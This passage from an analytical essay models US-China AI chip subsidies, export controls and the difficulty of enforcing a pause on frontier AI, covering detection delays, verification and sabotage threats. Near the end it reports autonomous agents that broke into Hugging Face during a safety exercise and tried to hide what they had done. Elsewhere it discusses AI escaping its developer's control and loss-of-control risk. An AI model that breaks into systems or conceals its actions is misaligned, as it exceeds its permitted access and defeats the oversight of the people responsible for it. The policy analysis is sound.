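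Europe and the Gulf states are harder to classify. In 2025 the European Commission announced a €20 billion fund for very large AI data centres, and state-backed companies in Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates are building their own. These projects mostly buy American chips, so they increase American chipmakers' sales. They compete with American companies only in renting out computing power, and in that market they resemble a following state's subsidy.

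Whether public money adds to private spending depends on what it pays for. The $39 billion for chip factories, spread over several years, is about 4 per cent of one year's AI capital spending, and a company that would have built a data centre anyway can keep the subsidy without spending more. But a 35 per cent credit on a $20 billion factory is worth $7 billion, enough to change where a company builds it. Public money probably matters more in China, since King's College London puts American private investment at about 12 times China's. But Huawei can't use that money to buy memory that nobody can make or sell to it.

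### Competition for buyers in other countries

The third-market model assumes no buyers at home, but most AI compute is in the United States. American businesses benefit from cheaper compute, so the government has a reason to subsidise it other than taking profit from China. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* models this within a single market, where a subsidy to the company that supplies the underlying AI model lowers that company's computing costs and improves the products other firms build on the model. Consumers always gain, but their gain exceeds the subsidy's cost only if the firms' costs are low enough.

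The United States and China do compete elsewhere. In *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, a Rhodium Group study, Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) rate the United States and its allies as dominant over China in semiconductors and cloud services, and the two sides as equal in AI models. China's cheap models, which customers can download and run themselves, appeal to foreign buyers with little computing power. But Goujon and colleagues argue that China needs access to foreign markets to create value beyond the models, for instance in connected devices. American policy also promotes exports, and the government's 2025 AI Action Plan supports selling allies a complete package of chips, models and services, according to *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026).

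Huawei has few chips to spare for export, so the model fits the rivalry in AI services better than the one in chips. Even in services, the revenue gap is large. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI firms earn about 10 per cent as much from AI as America's OpenAI and Anthropic combined. Many of these services also compete on posted prices, and under price competition a following state would do better to tax its exporter than to subsidise it.

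Chinese and American chips are only partial substitutes. Huawei's software is less mature, and Epoch AI expects Chinese developers to prefer Western chips for training whenever they can get them. The gap is smaller for tasks limited by how fast a chip can read its memory, where Huawei's flagship may offer about as much performance per dollar as Nvidia's. As the earlier calculations showed, the less alike two products are, the less either state can gain from a subsidy, and the less an agreement is worth.

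### What governments can see, and what they want

An agreement on compute subsidies would be hard to monitor. The Federal Reserve treats its figures for Chinese computing capacity as lower bounds because information is limited. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100 equivalents into China through 2025, with a median of 660,000, or roughly a third of the country's total compute. If outsiders can't estimate the number of smuggled chips to within a factor of five, they will struggle to detect a cheap lease or a soft loan.

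In the export model, secrecy is less of a problem because a subsidy shifts profit only if the rival firm knows about it. But a subsidy meant to give a government its own supply of chips for security reasons works even if it stays secret, so the rival firm is a much less reliable informer than in the model.

Both governments have also shown that they care about more than profit. The United States has blocked chip sales that Nvidia wanted to make, and China has discouraged its companies from buying chips they wanted. The earlier calculations found that the leading state's threat to subsidise is weaker when both states value their own industries in this way. China adopted a national semiconductor policy in 2014, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025). That was eight years before the American controls on AI chips, so lifting those controls would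 probably not end China's subsidies.

### Export controls as a punishment

A state that leads in compute can threaten to stop selling chips to its rival, a kind of threat that the aircraft manufacturers' governments did not use. The United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in 2022, then partly reversed the policy in December 2025, when President Trump said Nvidia could sell China its H200, a more capable successor to the H100.

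H200 shipments to China could not exceed half the quantity sold to American customers, and the chips had to pass independent testing in the United States, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) estimated that the rule could permit exports of up to one million chips. By May the US government had approved about ten Chinese buyers, but Nvidia had delivered nothing because the buyers pulled back after guidance from Beijing, according to Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200*.

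Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of H200s and related chips in the quarter that ended in October, but said on 17 November that it had stopped shipping them. It gave no reason. Around 600,000 H200s were then in Hong Kong, waiting for permission to enter mainland China.

The United States has moved to stop Chinese companies from renting the chips they can't buy. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains that after earlier controls, Southeast Asian countries became major importers of AI chips, and data centres there rented computing power to Chinese firms. A rule released on 16 November requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre that gives a Chinese-headquartered company access to more than a set amount of computing power. The threshold is equivalent to roughly 760 H100s, converted from the technical unit given in The National Law Review's *BIS Targets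 Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

The rule also requires licences for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Recipients with headquarters in the United States are exempt, though they must report monthly, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The exemption gives American data-centre companies an advantage over local and Chinese competitors in these five markets. It could shift profit to the American companies much as a subsidy would, at no cost to the treasury.

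Withholding chips may also be a cheap punishment. If sales to China are $2.4 billion a quarter, the United States would give up Nvidia's profit on those sales and up to about $600 million in tariffs each quarter. But Nvidia would recover much of its loss if the same factories could make chips for other customers. The January rule allows sales to China only if they don't reduce supply to American customers. If companies follow it strictly, the chips sold to China are extra output, and withholding them costs more.

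Export controls are nevertheless poorly suited to enforcing a no-subsidy agreement. For them to work, China would have to expect access to American chips if it stopped subsidising, and expect to lose that access if it started again. But the United States restricts chips because of what China could do with them, whether or not China subsidises its own. If China expects restrictions either way, the restrictions give it no reason to stop. The leading state's zero subsidy in the original model has the same weakness, since the other state expects it whether or not it subsidises.

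Beijing's limits on H200 imports further weaken the threat, since China has little to fear from losing chips it already discourages its companies from buying. It may discourage them partly because Washington could cut off the supply later. If so, threatening to cut off sales makes the chips less valuable to China, which weakens the threat. According to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*, Trump has suggested selling China Nvidia's more advanced Blackwell chips, but only in two or three years, when they are no longer the most advanced.

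Controls also make China's own chip industry more profitable by keeping out its strongest competitor. In the running example, the high-cost following firm that sells 4 per cent as much as its rival earns about 0.1, but would earn about 17.7 with the market to itself. A control can therefore encourage the investment that a no-subsidy agreement is meant to limit.

The controls are a heavy penalty for China, even though it can't avoid them by changing its subsidies. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) finds that the controls raised the cost and uncertainty of developing AI there, although companies such as DeepSeek adapted by using permitted chips more efficiently. Goujon and colleagues report that China's leading developers still describe limited compute as a main obstacle to competing with American firms.

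### China's answer in minerals

China can also withhold something its rival needs. In December 2024 it banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States in retaliation for expanded American chip controls, according to The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026). Manufacturers use these materials in semiconductors and military equipment, and China produces 99 per cent of the world's primary gallium. In 2025, after Trump announced new tariffs, China added controls on rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets and electronics. The Straits Times says China's export controls helped pressure Washington to back down in that year's trade war.

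The two governments reached a truce in late October 2025, and China suspended the ban the following month. On 24 November 2026 it extended the suspension to 27 January 2027. The ban on exports for American military use remains in force (Global Times, *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals*, 2026). General licensing requirements also remain, according to Voice of America's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026). Rare-earth shipments were still far below their earlier levels in November, according to *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026). China has therefore kept part of the penalty in place during the truce.

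The American rule on rented compute tested this arrangement. It took effect on 19 November, the day Trump met the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, in Shenzhen. China's Commerce Ministry said the restrictions violated the two leaders' understandings and threatened countermeasures, but five days later it extended its suspension of rare-earth controls. In The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*, the economist Alicia Garcia Herrero argues that China should hold off on reimposing the controls because doing so would destroy a truce it had worked hard to get. This is the familiar problem of forgiveness, but China extended the suspension for only two months, so it could still punish soon.

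This resembles the two-market remedy because the United States is strong in chips and China in minerals, so each can respond in one market to what the other does in another. But in Balboa and colleagues' remedy each state profits from punishing, whereas here a state that punishes usually stops its own companies from making sales. The truce also covers tariffs and export controls, and neither side has promised to limit its compute subsidies in return for the other's goods.

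The threats may also weaken over time. China is developing its own chips, while Goujon and colleagues urge the United States and its allies to build supply chains outside China. Suppose a state gains 3 a year from subsidising and would lose 10 in the first year of punishment. With a discount factor of 0.95, its discounted gains total 60. A permanent loss of 10 a year would total 190, enough to deter it. But if the loss shrank by 20 per cent each year as the state found other suppliers, it would total only about 40, and the state would subsidise. The threat would fail to deter the state if the loss shrank by more than about 11 per cent a year.

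### Models of compute policy

Trade models include the effects of subsidies on profits and buyers, but cheaper compute could also affect how safely companies develop AI. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) is an early attempt to model this. In the model, developers compete for a prize and divide their compute between performance, which improves their chance of winning, and safety, which reduces the chance of a disaster that hurts everyone.

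In the model, multiplying a developer's safety compute by *k* multiplies its safety by *k*^α, and multiplying its performance compute by *k* multiplies its performance by *k*^β. Higher performance makes safety harder to achieve, with θ measuring how much harder. If a developer multiplies all its compute by *k*, its safety therefore changes by a factor of

*k*^(α − θβ).

Safety here means the odds of avoiding a disaster. Suppose α and β are both 0.5 and a developer has odds of 9 to 1, or a 90 per cent chance of avoiding one. If θ is 1.5 and the developer doubles all its compute, the odds fall to about 7.6 to 1, or 88 per cent. If θ is 0.5, the same doubling raises them to about 10.7 to 1, or 91 per cent. In practice developers would also change how they divide their compute, but Jensen and colleagues find that for identical developers the outcome still depends on how θ compares with α/β. A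 higher compute price makes everyone safer if θ is greater than α/β, and less safe if it is smaller.

A no-subsidy agreement between similar rivals would raise the price of compute for both. In this model, that would improve safety only if performance makes safety sufficiently hard. Nobody knows the real value of θ, and it may differ between kinds of AI system. An argument for the agreement on safety grounds would therefore need evidence from outside the model that performance makes safety hard enough.

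Jensen and colleagues also find that a large enough subsidy to one developer can make a disaster as unlikely as one wishes, because that developer gets so far ahead that it no longer has to neglect safety to win. A small subsidy can make a disaster more likely. When developers differ in productivity, it is often safer to subsidise the more productive one. These results could be used to argue against a no-subsidy agreement, at least for a state with the leading developer. But they assume that one authority sets the prices and that the rival gets no matching subsidy. If a second government supported its own developer in response, the lead that makes a large subsidy safe could disappear.

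A more recent exercise, *GPS-Bench* (2026), used language models to play 13 governments, companies and other groups in the dispute over American chip controls. The simulated players formed 77 coalitions, none of which included both American and Chinese players. They invested in two rival build-outs, one Western and one Chinese. The simulated Chinese government kept favouring the controls because it could use them to justify self-reliance. This is weak evidence about real governments, since the researchers gave the models each player's record and motives, and the models may have repeated familiar accounts of the dispute. But it illustrates how a punishment can fail when its target sees some benefit in it.

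None of these models covers whether two governments that subsidise rival compute industries could enforce a promise to stop, and no public proposal for such an agreement appears to exist. According to Voice of America, the United States announced plans in November for a 20 per cent tariff on China over excess manufacturing capacity, but the tariff would penalise industrial policy in general and would not require a specific promise about compute.

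## Whether the logic applies to limits on frontier AI development

Frontier AI development means training systems more capable than any that exist. Two states could agree to slow, cap or pause it. As in a no-subsidy agreement, each state would give up something it wants in return for the other's restraint, and no court could force either to comply.

A rival's export subsidy can cost a state some profit, and the buyers gain from it, but a race to build frontier AI could end in an accident that harms everyone, including the winner, or could give the winner an advantage that its rival never overcomes. AI progress also accumulates, whereas each round of the subsidy model starts afresh. A state that secretly trains a better system still has it after the breach is discovered.

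*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) is an early model of several teams racing to build the first powerful AI, in which each team can go faster by taking fewer precautions. The danger can increase when there are more teams, when they are more hostile to each other, and, surprisingly, when they know more about each other. This last result complicates verification of an agreement, because an inspector who counts a rival's chips also learns how close the rival is to building powerful AI. But the result applies to teams that are already racing, and an inspector may also find that the rival has stopped.

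Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, asked when a state would use a new technology before learning how to make it safe. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the lagging state is not very capable, the lagging state uses the risky technology only if it catches up. A large gap can therefore restrain the weaker state without any agreement.

In models of AI races, the leader is the state whose developers have the most capable systems, rather than the one whose firm moves first. But to enforce an agreement, either kind of leader needs a threat that would hurt the follower and that it would be willing to carry out.

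### When resuming development is a threat

The obvious response to a breach is to resume development at full speed. The payoffs in the four tables below are illustrative rather than estimated. Each cell lists the leader's payoff first, and in every table the agreement gives the leader 10 a round and the follower 8.

In the first case, the threat works:

| Illustrative payoffs | Follower holds back | Follower develops |
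|---|---|---|
| **Leader holds back** | 10, 8 | 3, 11 |
| **Leader develops** | 12, 2 | 5, 4 |

A follower that breaks the agreement gets 11 until the leader responds and 4 afterwards. The leader wants to respond, because it gets 5 by developing and 3 by waiting. Two similar exporters face the same dilemma. The critical discount factor is 3/7, or about 0.43, for the follower and about 0.29 for the leader.

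In the second case, the leader would race whatever the follower did:

| Illustrative payoffs | Follower holds back | Follower develops |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader holds back** | 10, 8 | 3, 11 |
| **Leader develops** | 15, 2 | 12, 4 |

The leader gets 12 from a race and 10 from the agreement, so it will not keep the agreement even if the follower does. Since the follower expects a race either way, restraint would only reduce its own payoff from 4 to 2. A state whose exporter has much lower costs than its rival similarly prefers a subsidy war to a no-subsidy agreement. A government that is confident of winning the AI race safely may also prefer racing to an agreement.

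In the third case, the leader would hold back whatever the follower did:

| Illustrative payoffs | Follower holds back | Follower develops |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader holds back** | 10, 8 | 6, 11 |
| **Leader develops** | 7, 2 | 2, 4 |

This case is the closest match to the leading state whose best subsidy is zero. The follower gets a payoff of 11 by developing and has no reason to expect a response. A punishment that also hurts the leader could still deter the follower. If the leader resumed development for one round and both then returned to the agreement, deterrence would require a discount factor of at least 0.5 for the leader and at least 0.75 for the follower.

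Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, find this case in a game that two states play once. Each state either pauses or races towards superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human ability in almost every economically relevant field. Racing improves a state's chance of winning, but a state that wins by racing has a 15 per cent chance of losing control of the system. The main quantity in the model is the harm from losing control relative to the benefit of a safe win.

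Suppose the winner takes everything, the technology is moderately uncertain, and the leader would win four times in five if both states made the same choice. Under their formulas, the leader pauses whatever the follower does once the harm from losing control exceeds about 0.27 times the benefit of a safe win. The follower joins the pause only if the harm exceeds about 1.81 times that benefit. Between those figures, the leader pauses and the follower races. Both states consider losing control equally harmful, but the follower takes the risk because it would probably lose otherwise.

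If the two states were level, each would be willing to pause if the other did once the cost passed about 0.76. Below about 2.17, each would still race if it expected the other to race. Between those values, the states need reassurance more than a way to punish. Roussel and colleagues use results like these to answer critics such as the American Enterprise Institute, which argued that a unilateral moratorium would hand China an enormous advantage. They argue that a pause can serve a state's own interest if it fears losing control enough. Their argument is sound within the model, but it depends on how dangerous governments believe the technology to be.

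In the fourth case, resuming development endangers the leader as much as the follower:

| Illustrative payoffs | Follower holds back | Follower develops |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader holds back** | 10, 8 | 5, 11 |
| **Leader develops** | 12, 2 | −5, 1 |

If the leader resumed development after a breach, each state would lose 10. The leader would rather tolerate the breach, although the threat to resume would deter the follower if the follower believed it. If the follower were certain that the leader would develop, it would do better to stop, because it would get 2 instead of 1. Each state therefore wants to convince the other that it will not back down, and a follower that has already started developing is in a good position to do so.

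The leader could again accept a loss for one round to restore the agreement, which would be worthwhile at a discount factor of at least two thirds. But that calculation depends on later rounds in which the leader benefits from the restored agreement, and an accident during the punishment could prevent those rounds.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between two countries and shows how a credible threat can stop being credible. In the main example, the probability of catastrophe is 20 per cent if one country develops and 40 per cent if both do. A country that discovers a breach gets a payoff of 1.0 by resuming and 0.6 by waiting, so it resumes. If the risk when both develop were above about 53 per cent and nothing else changed, it would do better to wait.

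Gan's simulated development scenario is more dangerous than that, with an 80 per cent chance of catastrophe if both countries race from the start of the pause. At that level of risk, the leader would not respond to a breach, so no amount of monitoring could deter one. The danger that makes a pause valuable may therefore also make it impossible to enforce at first. Safety research during the pause gradually makes a race less deadly, and the leader's threat to respond becomes credible after 6.1 months.

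### How long a breach can stay hidden

The leader also has to discover the breach. Suppose it takes *k* rounds to respond. With the same symbols as before, the breaker gets *D* instead of *C* in each of those rounds and *N* in every round after that. It keeps the agreement only if

δ^*k* ≥ (*D* − *C*)/(*D* − *N*).

The right-hand side is the critical discount factor without a delay. For two identical exporters it was 0.31, so a four-round delay raises the discount factor they need to about 0.75. In the first AI table, the same delay raises the follower's requirement from 0.43 to about 0.81.

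A patient government can easily meet either figure. With yearly rounds and a discount factor of 0.95, the follower in the first table would keep the agreement even if a breach went unanswered for 16 years. This is hard to believe for AI, because the race could be over long before then.

Suppose the race ends for good with probability *h* each year, and that nothing either state does afterwards matters. This multiplies the discount factor by 1 − *h*, just as the risk of losing the market did for exporters. For the follower in the first table, this gives:

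| Chance each year that the race ends | Longest delay that still deters a breach |
|---|---|
| 0 | 16 years |
| 5% | 8 years |
| 10% | 5 years |
| 20% | 3 years |
| 40% | 1 year |

These figures are still too optimistic if a breach can end the race. Suppose the follower breaks the agreement for one round and has some chance of winning a lasting advantage worth 11 a round. If it fails, the leader resumes and the follower gets 4 a round. At a discount factor of 0.95, breaking the agreement is worthwhile if the chance of success is above about 55 per cent. If the lasting advantage is worth 22 a round, a chance of about 21 per cent is enough. A more patient government is hardly any easier to deter, because the lasting advantage also lies in the future. This is probably the most important difference from export subsidies, where patience makes an agreement between similar rivals easier to keep.

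Gan uses the term "response window" for the time available to respond to a secret advance. The follower in the model starts six months behind but needs 12 months to catch up with a leader that has stopped. About 81 per cent of the follower's initial progress comes from ideas that spread from the leader, and this source runs out as the gap closes.

The window shrinks during the pause even if both countries comply, because they keep adding chips and a secret programme that starts later can move faster. The follower's catch-up time falls to 8.6 months after one year and 5.7 months after two, although its visible gap with the leader has not changed.

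At the start of the pause, a 32 per cent chance of catching the follower in time is enough to deter it, because it would lose everything it hoped to gain if caught. But a follower that tried anyway would succeed 68 per cent of the time. To cut that to 10 per cent, the countries would need six times as much monitoring, which is more than three times as much as either would be willing to pay for.

As the window shrinks, the countries need more monitoring, until its cost equals the benefit of cooperating. In Gan's main example, they reach this limit after 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the limit to 31.8 months, and doubling it prevents the pause from starting. If the leader needs two months to restart its programme, the limit falls to 10.9 months. A verified promise to do the same safety research extends it to 25.5 months, because cooperation then becomes safer and more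 valuable.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has proposed that the United States and China pause AI development for five years from 2035. Gan's dates suggest that a long pause would need either monitoring that improves over time or a limit on the growth of computing power. They don't show that such a pause is impossible, since they depend on values chosen for illustration.

The pause is harder to keep when the rivals are similar, because they have less time to respond. A follower that is six months behind but has as much computing power as the leader would catch up in only 4.4 months, and in the main example no agreement could start. This is the opposite of the no-subsidy case, where similarity made an agreement easier to keep.

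Gan's model assumes that a breach is decisive once the follower passes the stopped leader. This assumption deserves particular caution because, in the simulation, a leader that waits out the full three-year pause and then restarts still reaches the final milestone first. If only that milestone matters, the follower gains much less by cheating. The game also covers only one review period, so neither country can impose further punishment later.

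### What inspectors would have to find

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a scenario in which the United States and China limit the size of new training runs after an AI system escapes its developer's control. Neither would trust the other to comply, so both would need a way to check.

The most detailed proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that expects superintelligence to cause human extinction if developers build it with anything like current methods. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) set limits based on the number of calculations used to train a system:

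| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² operations | No approval needed |
| From 10²² to 10²⁴ operations | Approval and monitoring |
| Above 10²⁴ operations | Prohibited |

Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. Governments would look for hidden chips through sales records, electricity use, inspections and whistleblowers. That would be a large task, since estimates of chip smuggling into China already vary widely.

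Counting chips would also become less useful over time. Scher and colleagues cite evidence that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. If that continued, a level that now takes 10²⁴ operations would take 10²² after about 4.2 years, and a developer could then reach it without approval.

They would therefore ban research that makes frontier training more efficient. They think this is possible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, and governments could interview them and protect whistleblowers. But an idea is easier to hide than a data centre, so the research ban seems the weakest part of the plan.

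The draft lets countries keep their existing chips so that people can continue using current AI. A state that left the agreement could therefore start training quickly. If countries dismantled the chips and the factories that make them, rebuilding might take a decade or more. Scher and colleagues accept the shorter warning time to make the agreement less burdensome, and they rely on verification and the will to enforce it.

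Another approach is to build the checks into the chips. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) considers which kind of agreement would least improve the first defector's chance of winning the race. An agreement based on verification would probably be more stable, even though a state could abandon it suddenly, because a defector would find it harder to build a large lead. This assumes that nobody could compromise the checks.

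Verification also carries security risks. Gan notes an argument by Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman that arms control is rare because the openness needed to prove compliance can make a country less secure. An inspector inside a data centre may learn how to copy or attack it. The model includes only the money and effort spent on monitoring, so governments may accept less monitoring than the model suggests.

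### Ways to punish without resuming the race

Scher and colleagues propose a coalition led by the United States and China. The coalition would withhold chips and chipmaking equipment from countries that stayed out, impose sanctions on a country that tried to build superintelligence, and disrupt the project if sanctions failed. These threats should be fairly credible against a smaller country, because the two largest AI powers would be on the same side.

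They are much less convincing if one of those two powers breaks the agreement. The council that governs the agreement would start with only the United States and China as members, so the injured state could not count on it to act. Scher and colleagues recognise that leaders might then consider ending the agreement and building superintelligence themselves. If superintelligence would kill everyone, as the group at MIRI expects, that is an extreme version of the fourth table.

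Sabotage avoids part of this problem. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that a state that bids for AI dominance should expect its rivals to sabotage the project, first with cyberattacks and, if necessary, with physical attacks on data centres. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with nuclear deterrence.

Sabotage, unlike resuming development, can stop the rival's project without starting a second dangerous one. In the fourth table, the leader gets 5 if it tolerates the breach and 10 if the agreement is restored. Even one round of restored cooperation would therefore justify sabotage that reduced its payoff by up to 5, including losses from any retaliation. The follower can also threaten sabotage, which could restrain a leader that would otherwise race no matter what the follower did.

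But the saboteur has to find the project in time, be reasonably sure that an attack would set it back, and accept the risk of a wider conflict. The target can respond by hiding its data centres or spreading them out. Gan also cites Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum's point that technological advances can make deterrence temporary. Mistakes are also much more serious than in a trade dispute, where a mistaken tariff costs money. Attacking a data centre wrongly suspected of breaking the agreement could start a war.

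The leader could instead offer the follower something in return for complying. In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) model a pact in which the follower gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other technical discoveries. The leader can punish a breach by ending the sharing, which is easier to believe than a threat to join a dangerous race. But it can't take back what it has already shared. When technological supremacy is very valuable, the pact works only if the gap between the two states is neither too small nor too large.

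This resembles paying a following state not to subsidise, and is far from current American policy. President Trump does not want the United States to share its technological lead with China, according to Voice of America's *US, China plan AI incident channel*.

### Promises by firms

Most of the promises about frontier development in 2026 came from companies. In February, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new policy, it would not pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

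This condition makes sense for a single company, because a pause by a developer that is behind may do little to slow the frontier. But it gives competitors no reason to pause. Anthropic's restraint depends on the size of its lead, so competitors cannot earn that restraint by holding back themselves, just as rival states cannot earn a leading state's zero subsidy that way.

On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He called for outside evaluators working inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of development, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed only to the first, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same, as ANI reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026).

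Evaluators inside a company could notice a forbidden training run much sooner than a competitor could, which would shorten the detection delay. But the companies would still need the second step to limit how fast anyone develops AI, and an agreement between competitors to slow down could break competition law unless the government approved it.

Firms have one advantage over states in that a government can pass a law binding them all and a court can enforce it. The White House accord of 29 September did not use this advantage. Six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, promised internal controls, outside auditors and board oversight. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) described the accord as voluntary and legally unenforceable, although Trump called it "morally binding".

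Even a binding American law would not restrain Chinese developers. Scher and colleagues estimate that a pause by the United States alone might last about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. Gan estimates about a year, because Chinese developers would have less to copy once American developers stopped. Either way, a long pause would need a promise from China.

### Talks between states

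The US and Chinese governments have begun to talk about AI, but not about limits on AI development. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that they agreed in September to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the White House said would meet by November. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described its purpose in a speech that the Russian state outlet Sputnik reported on 11 November in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). He said the two sides were setting up a direct channel to warn each other of serious AI incidents and expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release.

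An incident channel is useful even without an agreement to enforce, since neither side gains if the other mistakes an accident for an attack. But the consultant Paul Triolo told Voice of America that each government would first need to make its own companies report incidents. In his view, one likely reason for a warning would be an autonomous AI agent breaking into the other country's computer systems. In a recent case, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and tried to hide what they had done.

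Chris McGuire, a former official at the US National Security Council, said that the modest results of the September summit might already be close to the most the US-China relationship would allow. He thinks China is behind but close enough to believe it can catch up. Restraint would mean giving up that chance, and the narrow gap would also leave the United States little time to respond to a breach.

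At the Shenzhen meeting in November, Xi called for China and the United States to guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. The Straits Times reported that the Chinese summary of the meeting also included a promise of greater cooperation on AI.

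Bessent later said the leaders had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions that use AI. No written statement from the talks included this, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Without a text, the two sides could easily disagree about what counts as a breach. The understanding also limits only how armed forces use AI, not how capable the systems may become.

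In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Bessent said that the understanding would not affect the competition for AI supremacy. He said American laboratories needed to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. A Chinese official who took this literally would conclude that the United States intends to race regardless of what China does, as in the second table, and that China therefore has little reason to offer restraint.

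Still, McGuire thought the dialogue could help both governments understand the risks of advanced AI. In the example based on Roussel and colleagues' formulas, the follower would join a pause without any threat if both governments came to see the cost of losing control as twice the benefit of a safe win, instead of equal to it. But the leader would have to be pausing already, and Trump has said that the United States opposes "anything to control or stifle" superintelligence.
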